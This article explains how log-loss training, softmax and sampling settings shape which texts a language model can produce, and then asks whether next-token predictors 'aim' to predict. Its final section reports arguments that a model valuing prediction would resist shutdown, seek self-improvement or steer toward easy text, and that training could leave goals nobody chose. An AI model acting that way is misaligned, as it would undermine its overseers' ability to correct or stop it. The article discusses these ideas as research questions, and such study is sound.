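# Whether training on next-token prediction limits what a language model can output

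## What log loss trains a language model to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on this kind of training, although their developers train them further before release.

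Some critics suspect that training a language model to predict text limits what it can write. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports a growing belief that a next-token predictor is only an "improv artist", fluent from word to word and unable to plan. A related worry is that a network trained to predict what people write can write only what people would write, or will always favour predictable text. How much of this is right depends on what log loss trains the model to do, which is usually misdescribed as giving the most likely continuation.

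### From text to probabilities

A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word, a fragment of one, a punctuation mark or a space. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

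At each position in a text, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, suppose only three tokens could follow "She poured the tea into her", with scores of 1.946 for "cup", 0.693 for "mug" and 0 for "saucer". Raising *e* to these scores gives about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

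Training needs no human labels, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the program shifts the sequence by one place, so that each token becomes the target for the position before it, and a chunk of five tokens yields four predictions. A mask stops each position from using the tokens to its right. All the predictions run in one pass, each from the real preceding text, which is called teacher forcing. The network's outputs during this stage don't change the text it has to predict. Suppose the text reads "She poured the tea into her cup", and the network gives "saucer" a probability of 0.99 where the author wrote "cup". The next prediction still starts from the sentence with "cup".

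When a trained model generates text, there is no author's text to supply the next token, so the program feeds each token it chooses back in as input. This is called autoregressive generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish it from teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token from the real text before it, because the two can fail separately. A model may predict well from real text but make errors when continuing its own output, or teacher forcing may never have taught it to predict well.

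### The penalty and its minimum

Log loss (also called cross-entropy) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, and 1 gives 0 bits. Software usually uses natural logarithms, so Raschka's figures for 0.5 and 0.01 are 0.693 and 4.605.

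On any single prediction, more confidence in the token that came up would have been cheaper. But similar contexts recur with different continuations, and what matters then is the average. Write *q* for the true probabilities of the next token and *p* for the model's. The average loss is −Σ *q* log *p*, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting log *q* inside the sum splits it in two:

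average log loss = −Σ *q* log *q* + Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*) = H(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*)

H(*q*) is the entropy of the source, its average surprise, and no model can reduce it. KL(*q*‖*p*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra average surprise from using *p* when the true distribution is *q*. It is never negative. For any positive number *t*, ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, so Σ *q* ln(*p*/*q*) is at most Σ (*p* − *q*), which is at most zero, and equality holds only when *p* and *q* agree everywhere. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

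In the tea example, let 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 be the true probabilities. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.157 bits, which is the entropy. A model that assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 1.403 bits. The difference, 0.246 bits, is the divergence. A model that assigns equal probabilities has an average loss of 1.585 bits, and one that assigns "cup" a probability of 1 has an infinite loss the first time somebody writes "mug".

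The direction of each training step shows the same thing. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that log loss directly raises the probability of only the token that occurred, and lowers the others only because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaged over many occurrences, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is *p* − *q*. For the overconfident model, that is +0.2 for "cup", −0.15 for "mug" and −0.05 for "saucer". Training therefore lowers the score of "cup", even though it is the most likely word, because the model had given it too much probability.

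Statisticians worked out this property for weather forecasters long before there were language models. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but many natural-looking rules are not. Suppose a rule's score were the probability given to the token that occurs. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.7 for "cup" and 0.2 and 0.1 for two other tokens, she would expect to score 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.7 by reporting complete certainty in "cup". That rule would train a model to exaggerate, which log loss does not. The optimum under log loss is called "honest" in this forecasting sense, which has nothing to do with the model's character.

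The argument carries over from single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a complete text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the losses add up to its negative logarithm. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses this to connect prediction to file compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store any text in at most two bits more than its total log loss under the model. The paper's decomposition has the same form as the one above, but its entropy and divergence are those of distributions over whole documents. A perfect next-token predictor, sampled one token at a time, would therefore produce complete texts, including strange ones, in the same proportions as the source.

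The theorem concerns the average over a source, but a corpus is a finite sample from that source. After a long enough context, the corpus usually contains only one continuation, so a network would get the lowest possible loss on the corpus by memorising it and giving every recorded token a probability of 1. That network would do badly on new text, where developers want low loss. Developers only approximate this goal, and Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

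"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary training enforces a weak form of calibration. The argument concerns the set of strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's samples fall in this set more or less often than real text does, then multiplying the probabilities of those strings by some common factor and renormalising would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore show little mismatch once training has brought it to a minimum. The requirement is weak because a model that spread its probability evenly over all strings would also meet it.

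A language model can assign accurate probabilities and still generate false sentences. Suppose the corpus contains many statements of people's birthdays, but the model has no information about one person's birthday. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss spreads the probability evenly over the calendar. Sampling from that forecast produces a specific date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues use cases like this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

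### What the prompt changes

Every probability so far has been conditional on the preceding text, which includes the prompt. In Krishnamurthy's account, the prompt is the first segment of the token sequence and has no special status once generation starts. Log loss favours the distribution of continuations that follow such a prompt, which can differ greatly from the distribution of text in general.

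Consider a page that reads "Here are twenty random lowercase letters:". A fluent English sentence is far more common than gibberish on the web as a whole, and it is a poor forecast here. If the letters that follow such lines really were random, the best forecast would give each letter a probability of 1/26, at a cost of about 4.7 bits per letter and 94 bits for the twenty. Any particular string would have a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁹, and nonsense as a class would still be close to certain. (People who type "random" letters favour some keys over others, and the optimum would copy their habits along with the rest.)

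A low log loss doesn't imply bland text, because the model is trained to predict what follows a given prompt, and that text may be strange. The loss can't fall below the entropy of the source, and a model that reaches that minimum has to be as unpredictable as the source. If a prompt calls for a jumble of words and the source supplies one, a model that answered with sensible prose would have a higher loss than one that produced a jumble.

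### Sampling settings

The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and the training loss doesn't determine how a program uses that distribution to produce text. The usual setting is temperature, a number by which the program divides all the scores before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures make it sharper, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution toward an even spread over the vocabulary. Top-k sampling chooses only among the *k* tokens with the highest scores.

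For the tea example, assuming a model that has learned the true probabilities, the settings work out as follows.

| Setting | cup / mug / saucer | Entropy of the output (bits) | Log loss on the source (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 1.157 | 1.157 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.512 | 1.425 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.20 | 1.465 | 1.257 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.78 / 0.22 / 0 | 0.764 | infinite |

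Any change from temperature 1 raises this model's log loss. People lower the temperature anyway, because real models are imperfect and lowering it slightly gives cleaner text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this tradeoff on Llama and Qwen models that continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs. They measured each model's log loss on human text and its entropy on its own text, which should match in a well-calibrated model. Lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 reduced the entropy and raised the log loss, as the table shows.

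Log loss trains a language model to match the probabilities in its source text. Always choosing the most likely token departs far from those probabilities, although it is the setting that best fits the popular picture of a language model. In a hundred independent choices with the probabilities from the tea example, the most likely sequence is "cup" every time. That sequence has a probability of 0.7 to the power of 100, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and text from the actual source would contain "cup" about seventy times. Text that never used the second most likely word would be easy to tell from human writing. When a model's output is dull, the sampling settings are therefore among the first things to check.

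### Base models and post-training

A base model is a model that has been trained only to predict the next token on a large corpus. It continues documents, so when given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. The assistants most people use have also been through post-training. There are several kinds of post-training, and they relate to log loss in different ways.

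Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations with the same log loss (cross-entropy), often counting only the tokens of the assistant's reply. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that minimising this loss still minimises the divergence from a data distribution, so the optimal model's probabilities match the distribution of the example assistant's replies.

Reinforcement learning changes what the model is trained to do. The model writes complete answers, each answer is scored, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. The scores may come from a second network that has learned human preferences, or from a program that runs tests on code or checks a sum. Many versions also penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. In Krishnamurthy's formulation, the ideal model's probability for each answer is proportional to the earlier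 probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by a constant. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by three times that constant, its odds relative to the other rise about twentyfold. The earlier probability reflects how often people would have written the answer, so that frequency still affects the result.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of their models, like the low-temperature ones, had lower entropy and higher log loss on human text than the base models, and that the largest ended up with too little entropy. A habit in a released assistant may therefore come from next-token training or from what came after it, and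 testing the assistant alone can't determine which.

### Possible, probable, pursued

The claim that log loss "constrains" what a model writes runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A language model can output a text if the text's probability is above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability because *e* to any finite power is positive, so sampling at temperature 1 rules out no string, except through rounding in the computer. Top-k sampling does rule strings out, but whoever runs the model chooses whether to use it. The formal proofs about reachable outputs start from the fact that softmax gives every token a positive probability.

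In practice, a text's probability matters more than whether it is possible. A string with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is possible, but nobody will ever see it. Training strongly influences these probabilities. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend reasoning from the training objective to the behaviour, much as biologists reason from aerodynamics to the flight of birds. They expect models to do better on tasks whose correct answer is probable text. Only experiments can show how strong this effect is, and in which models.

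Log loss compares a model's prediction with a token that is already in the text. In nanoGPT, a small public implementation that Krishnamurthy walks through, the code computes a loss only when the caller supplies the true next tokens. The generation routine doesn't supply them; it divides the model's scores by the temperature, draws a token and appends it. Log loss therefore doesn't penalize a deployed model for writing a surprising sentence, and the model's parameters don't change. Reinforcement learning does score the model's own writing, but only during training, after the model has produced an answer, and the score is a reward rather than a log loss. If a company later trains on conversations it has collected, the loss again applies to finished text. If a deployed model does aim to be predictable, that aim would have to be stored in its parameters as a result of training, and researchers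 disagree about whether training produces such an aim.

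## Which outputs a trained model can produce at all

### Every string has some probability

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including the token that marks the end of a text, so sampling at temperature 1 can produce any finite string after any prompt and then stop. Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the lowest score is never more than *R* below the highest. The sum in the softmax formula has *V* terms, none larger than *e*ᴿ times the smallest, so the least likely token has a probability of at least *e*⁻ᴿ/*V*. A string of *n* tokens then has a probability of at least (*e*⁻ᴿ/*V*)ⁿ.

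With *R* = 30 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the minimum probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one token and 10⁻³⁵⁵ for a string of twenty. However, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a token's probability to exactly zero if it falls below about 10⁻⁴⁵, which requires a score more than 100 below the highest.

This argument holds for any network that ends in a softmax, even an untrained one, so it doesn't depend on log loss. Training can still lower a string's probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

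### What truncation removes

With top-k sampling, a model can no longer produce every string. If *k* = 50, a string can follow a given prompt only if each of its tokens ranks among the fifty most probable at its position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that leaves about 10³⁴ possible twenty-token strings, or one in 10⁶⁰. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, which leaves exactly one output for each prompt.

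*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models systematically produce kitsch, meaning work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. One step in the argument is that next-token training makes stylistically new text unlikely, and that truncation methods such as top-k can make it impossible.

Truncation can make an exact wording impossible after a particular prompt. In the tea example, top-k sampling with *k* = 2 never produces "saucer" after "She poured the tea into her". But the ranking depends on the prompt, and "saucer" might well come first after "The cup overflowed and tea ran down into the". A new style also rarely depends on a single token. A program that chose the fortieth-ranked token at every step would write something very odd while staying within top-50 sampling. Truncation makes a style impossible only if the style needs tokens that stay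 outside the top *k* after every prompt the user is willing to try. This is a substantial restriction when *k* is very small, but a weak one when *k* is 50.

Klinge and colleagues cite earlier work on truncation for this step, but their own experiment doesn't vary the sampling method. They took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract each story's premise, then write a new story from the premise alone. In 59.5% of 505 votes, readers found the model's story kitschier. The figure was 85.1% among readers who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged content, and 31.8% among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers enjoyed the model's story more in 67% of votes. The experiment tested only one assistant, after post-training, and Klinge and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human preferences with the mass appeal of such stories, so the ratings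 can't show what next-token training or truncation contributed.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Greedy decoding outputs only the highest-scoring token at each step. The way the network computes scores might prevent some tokens from ranking first after any prompt. The network condenses the text so far into a hidden vector of *d* numbers, and it stores an output vector of *d* numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Some models then add a constant for each token, called a bias. The vocabulary usually contains many times more than *d* tokens.

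Suppose *d* is 2 and there are five tokens, with output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (0, −1) and E = (0.1, 0.1). For a hidden vector (*x*, *y*), the first four tokens score *x*, −*x*, *y* and −*y*, so the highest of their scores is the larger of |*x*| and |*y*|. E scores 0.1 × (*x* + *y*), which is at most a fifth of that, so it never has the single highest score. At (0, 0), all five tie.

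| Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.203 |
| (5, 3) | 0.869 | 0.00004 | 0.118 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |
| (10, 0) | 0.9998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The probability of E is never zero and peaks at about 0.203. Sampling will produce E occasionally, but greedy decoding won't, except perhaps by breaking the tie at (0, 0).

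Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the general rule for models without biases. The convex hull of the output vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, here a diamond with corners at A, B, C and D. A token whose vector lies inside the hull can never have the highest score, because its vector is a weighted average of others. E, for instance, is 0.5 of A plus 0.4 of B plus 0.1 of C, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Such a token also can't have a probability above one half. Demeter and colleagues give the example of "the United States of", after which a good model should be nearly certain of "America" but couldn't be if the vector for "America" lay inside the hull.

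The researchers looked for interior words in small models trained on Wikipedia text. In one recurrent network, an older design, their approximate search flagged 6,155 words when the vectors had 50 entries and 2,064 when they had 200. These counts depend partly on a threshold the researchers chose so that the search would flag at least 1,000 words, which makes the probabilities better evidence. For each of the 500 flagged words that did best, they recorded the highest probability it reached anywhere in the training text. These peaks averaged 0.004% in the recurrent network with 50 entries and 0.113% with 200. In a stronger model, the handicap was still severe with 50 entries, when the average was 0.4%, but much weaker with 200, when it was 40%, not far below the 51.4% for randomly chosen words.

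Two years later, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) introduced an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. It uses linear programming to search for a hidden vector that would rank a given token first, within a generous limit on the vector's entries. If the search fails, no such vector exists within that limit. The test also handles biases. They applied it to 150 public models and found that none of the seven language models, which included GPT-2, had a token that could never rank first. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and garbled fragments that hardly ever occurred in training. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more language models and finding no such token.

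Vector length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the affected translation models used vectors with 512 entries and some unaffected ones used vectors with 256. Grivas and colleagues also caution that the test covers only the last layer, so a hidden vector that would rank a token first may exist even if the rest of the network rarely or never produces it. Even so, the results give little reason to think that output vectors keep ordinary words from ranking first in models of this size or larger.

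### Which distributions a prompt can elicit

The output vectors restrict whole distributions as well as single tokens. For example, the five-token model cannot choose fairly between A and B while never picking anything else. A and B are equally likely only if the first entry of the hidden vector is zero, and then both score 0. C and D score *y* and −*y*, and *e*ʸ + *e*⁻ʸ is at least 2, so C and D together are at least as likely as A and B together, and neither A nor B can get much above 0.2. The same model can still give A nearly all the probability, or spread the probability evenly over all five tokens.

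Real models face a version of this restriction, called the softmax bottleneck, because they compute tens of thousands of token scores from a hidden vector with far fewer entries. They therefore cannot exactly produce most distributions over the vocabulary. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) measured how close GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B could get to a chosen distribution when only the prompt could change, not the parameters.

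The researchers built each target distribution by starting from random scores and adjusting them until the distribution had a chosen entropy, from zero, where one token has all the probability, to the maximum, where every token is equally likely. They then searched for a five-position prompt that minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and the model's next-token distribution. They ran this search from several random starting points and used the lowest divergence to measure how hard the target was to produce.

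The program searched for two main kinds of prompt, hard and soft. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, which the program replaced one position at a time, from left to right, using the slope of the divergence to estimate which token would reduce the divergence most. A soft prompt consists of vectors that need not match any token. A network normally looks up an input vector for each token of its prompt, but the program can supply other vectors and adjust them by gradient descent, the method used to train the network. Soft prompts generally came closer to the targets, as expected, since they can take values that no text can. When Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds, the fit improved as the number of soft positions grew.

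In all four models, the divergence was small for targets with very low entropy, rose as the entropy increased, and fell again as the entropy neared its maximum. Longer prompts didn't change this pattern. In the middle range, the models' distributions tended to have more entropy than the targets.

The shape of the target distribution mattered as well as its entropy. Among targets with the same entropy, those with a few tokens far more likely than the rest were easier to approximate, especially if a single token dominated.

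Distributions that a language model had produced were also easier to produce with a prompt than random distributions of the same entropy. Wang and colleagues fed Llama3.2-1B random sequences of tokens, recorded its next-token distributions, and used these as targets. Part of the advantage comes from this setup, because each target is known to have a prompt that produces it. But the targets were still easier than random ones of the same entropy after the researchers shuffled which token received which probability, and so were distributions taken from other models. This suggests that the typical shape of a model's output, with a few likely tokens and a long tail, accounts for much of the advantage.

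Wang and colleagues rejected log loss as the explanation for the difficulty in the middle range of entropy. Under that explanation, rewarding only the token that occurred teaches the model to produce low-entropy distributions, so difficulty should keep rising with entropy. Instead, it falls again near the maximum. Networks with random parameters, which had never been trained, also showed the same rise and fall. This second finding is the stronger evidence, because a pattern that exists before training can't come from the training loss.

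They leave the cause open but suggest the transformer architecture or the softmax step. The five-token model shows one way softmax could produce the pattern. A target with very low entropy mainly requires one token to score far above the others, and a target with maximum entropy requires only equal scores. A random target in between specifies a different score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and one hidden vector can't produce all of those scores at once. This would also explain why targets with peaks are easier to match, because a few large probabilities then account for most of the divergence.

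A failed search in this experiment doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists, and the results varied with the search's starting point. Training also has some effect, even if it doesn't cause the rise and fall. In a small additional test, the targets gave equal probability to 100 nouns, verbs, adjectives or proper nouns, and instruction-tuned models came less close to them than their base versions did. None of these prompts had to make sense, so the results don't show whether a model produces a distribution that a user requests in ordinary language.

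### Whether some input produces any given output

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether a trained network can produce any given output from some input. A function with this property is called surjective. Their main result concerns a design that most modern transformers use. Each block normalises its input to a limited size, computes a correction from the normalised version, and adds the correction to the original input. Because the normalised input is limited in size, the correction can't exceed some maximum size *M*.

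The proof is short when the input and output are single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose the target output is 10 and the correction is at most *M* = 3 in either direction. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. The output changes continuously between them, so some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. They apply it to the map that takes an input to the target minus that input's correction. Any point that this map takes to itself is an input that produces the target. Since a chain of surjective functions is surjective, the result extends to a whole stack of blocks. The proof doesn't require log loss or any other kind of training.

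The proof requires adding the original input back. Jiang and Haghtalab show that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, doesn't generally have the property on its own.

Surjectivity concerns which hidden vectors the network can produce, so it is a separate property from softmax giving every token a positive probability, which concerns sampling. Suppose a token's output vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's output vector. If some input then produces a very long hidden vector in the same direction, the token's probability approaches 1. E in the five-token model fails this condition because its output vector's dot product is 0.02 with itself and 0.1 with A's. Surjectivity can't bring a token's probability close to 1 if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors. Models such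 as GPT-2 also normalise the final hidden vector before computing scores, which limits its length and therefore how close to 1 a probability can come.

To demonstrate the result, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. GPT-2 was released in 2019, so the sentence can't have been in its training data. They conclude that a model's ability to output a text isn't, by itself, evidence that it was trained on the text. They also conclude that safety training alone can't guarantee that a model never produces harmful output, although the theorem gives no efficient way to find inputs that produce such output.

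The demonstration differs from ordinary generation because it used vectors of any value as inputs and read the sentence from the last layer at all positions. In ordinary generation, a prompt can supply only vectors that belong to tokens, and the model then writes one token at a time, adding each one to its input. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't apply directly to that case. They also prove a limit on a network that produces one hidden vector, takes it as its next input and produces a second. The second vector equals the first plus a correction of limited size, so no prompt can make the network produce two vectors farther apart than that limit.

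### What real prompts can reach

*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* treats choosing a prompt as a problem in control theory, the study of how to bring a system into a desired state with the inputs available. The number of possible prompts of a given length limits how many different outputs they can produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts, and greedy decoding gives one output for each. These prompts can therefore produce at most one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs, and each further token of output divides that maximum by 50,000.

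*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) uses a similar count that also covers sampling. After any one prompt, at most 1,000 answers can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. There are 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts, so together they can give that much probability to at most 1,000 × 50,000¹⁰ answers, about one in 10⁴⁴ of the possible twenty-token strings. Every string remains possible after every prompt, but short prompts can make almost none of them likely. Better training can't remove this limit, because the count doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

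*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting to soft prompts. A vector of unrestricted numbers could hold unlimited information, but a computer distinguishes numbers only to some precision ε. If each entry has a size of at most *r*, a soft prompt of *m* vectors with *d* entries each has at most (1 + 2*r*/ε) to the power of *dm* distinguishable versions. The maximum length at which every output string could be reachable therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that length, the reachable share of strings shrinks exponentially.

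Meyer and colleagues optimised soft prompts of one to five vectors to make a model with frozen weights exactly reproduce a chosen string, either a passage from a book or a sequence of random tokens. Success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Even the most refined theoretical limit on length was about 5 to 11 times higher than the measured one, depending on the model. The models did reproduce random strings, but the same number of vectors could elicit longer passages from books. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this is because natural text has regularities, so the prompt has to specify less. Training on text thus seems to make text-like outputs easier to elicit without confining the model to them.

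The paper also claims that each transformer has only a finite set of accessible outputs, however long the prompt. Its formal definition of "accessible" covers only greedy decoding, so the introduction overstates the result when it says that "no choice of prompt, context length, or inference strategy" can produce the rest. Meyer and colleagues note that sampling can still produce an inaccessible string, but with a probability of at most one half. (If the probability were higher, each of the string's tokens would have a probability above one half and would rank first, so greedy decoding would have produced the string.) The claim for prompts of any length also assumes that the model can't distinguish prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution, which the paper calls a non-trivial assumption.

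In support, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to length 50 and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was near 100% on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed between models. But the models were never trained on strings longer than 50, which could explain the collapse even if there is no limit on what they can output. A model that fails to copy a string when given one prompt might still produce it when given another.

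Prompts are also more limited than direct changes to a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) considers activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to those numbers. A fixed-length context window allows only finitely many prompts, and each produces one set of activations, but activations can vary continuously. Steering therefore almost surely puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce. A prompt may still be able to produce the same text as the steered network, because many different internal states lead to the same next token.

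## Whether a model trained to predict text aims to predict it

The limits described so far come from softmax, the sampling settings and the length of the prompt. Training would add another limit if it made a model aim to predict text well, because such a model might favour predictable text even when the prompt called for something strange.

People in this dispute use "aim" in two senses. In the behavioural sense, a network aims to predict the next token if its outputs predict it well, as those of base models clearly do on ordinary text. In the stronger sense, a network has an aim only if it represents a result and selects outputs that bring that result closer, as a thermostat compares the room with its setting and turns the heating on or off. A network with the stronger aim would give the same probabilities as an equally accurate network without it, except where a prediction can change what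 happens next.

### Two readings of the training loss

One view, common on AI safety forums, is that a base model aims only to predict text. Training adjusted its parameters using only the loss on next tokens, so if parts of the network track a character's plans, they do so because this improved the predictions. Some who hold this view make an exception for models after reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers. Others think that reinforcement learning mostly biases the predictions towards a few useful problem-solving tricks, and that an assistant's reply is still a prediction of what an imaginary assistant would write.

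Their main evidence is hallucination. Asked for a biography, an assistant may mix invented details with real ones, although no source misled it and it has nothing to gain. A forecast of what a well-informed assistant would write could easily contain the same mix, but so could the output of any network with accurate probabilities and a program to sample from them. The earlier birthday example showed how sampling produces a specific false date, without assuming anything about the model's aims. Hallucination is therefore evidence that a model's statements aren't simply reports of what it has reason to believe, but it doesn't show that the model aims to predict.

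They also point out that a model's outputs never change the data it sees during pre-training. They argue that a little more training won't turn a network with no experience of influencing anything into an agent that acts on the world. This argument also weakens their own position, because such a network has had no chance to learn to make its data easier to predict.

On the opposing view, a loss can shape a network without becoming its goal. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can use an evolved brain to keep a vow of celibacy. The essay also draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its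 next sensory input. A child who learned addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word is still adding when they do a sum. On this account, calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses how the system was trained with how it works.

The essay gives the example of research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the quantities involved as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. This is much more complex than looking up which token usually follows the last one. It shows that training on prediction can produce elaborate machinery, but not whether the network has an aim, because a network could use that machinery with or without one.

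The comparison with evolution also allows that a network could have aims other than prediction. People don't pursue reproduction above everything else, but evolution did give them goals, such as food and sex, that used to lead to it. Training on log loss might likewise leave a network with goals that nobody chose. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI trained to be very good at prediction would probably not care only about prediction, and would end up with strange pursuits of its own. It also suggests that predicting a complicated world would require parts that steer, if only to direct the network's attention to what matters. These arguments concern what training might produce and don't identify such goals in any existing base model.

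*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that an agent that valued predicting text would make text easier to predict when it could, try to improve itself, and resist being shut down. Conjecture considers such behavior very unexpected in a GPT model, because nothing in the training rewards it.

If base models don't make text easy for themselves to predict, that is evidence against an aim of predicting well over a whole text, but not against a narrower aim of predicting each output well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor would therefore pass Conjecture's test even if it did aim at accuracy.

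### Why training doesn't reward easy text

The argument that a model doesn't learn to steer towards predictable text rests on teacher forcing. During training, the network makes each prediction from the author's text, regardless of what it predicted earlier, so each prediction affects only its own term in the loss.

Suppose many letters in the corpus contain the words "After the war she went", and half of them continue with "home" and half with "abroad". After "home", the rest of the letter is routine, and an accurate model's total loss on it is only 2 bits. After "abroad", the rest is more varied, and the loss is 10 bits. The table gives the average total loss for three predictions. The last column is for a hypothetical kind of training in which the letter continues from the word the model samples, and the program scores the model on that text.

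| Probability given to "home" | Loss on the author's text (bits) | Loss on the model's own text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 7.74 | 3.27 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.00 |

Under teacher forcing, the rest of the letter adds 6 bits to the loss on average whatever the model predicts, because the writers have already decided where she went. Favouring "home" only makes the first prediction worse. If the program scored the model on its own text, favouring "home" would cut the loss by more than half, and the best policy would be to choose "home" every time.

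Teacher forcing thus penalises a network that favours easy tokens everywhere. A network could avoid the penalty only by favouring them just when its output would become part of the text, which never happens in this kind of training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the data then give no incentive for or against this, because they contain no case in which the model's prediction influenced the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't. What the network does when its predictions do influence the text depends on how it generalises from this data.

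In practice, prediction and data aren't perfectly separate. A corpus may contain text that a close predecessor of the model wrote or influenced. It also contains passages in which people reason about the effects of their own forecasts, and a network that learns to predict those passages might learn the reasoning too.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

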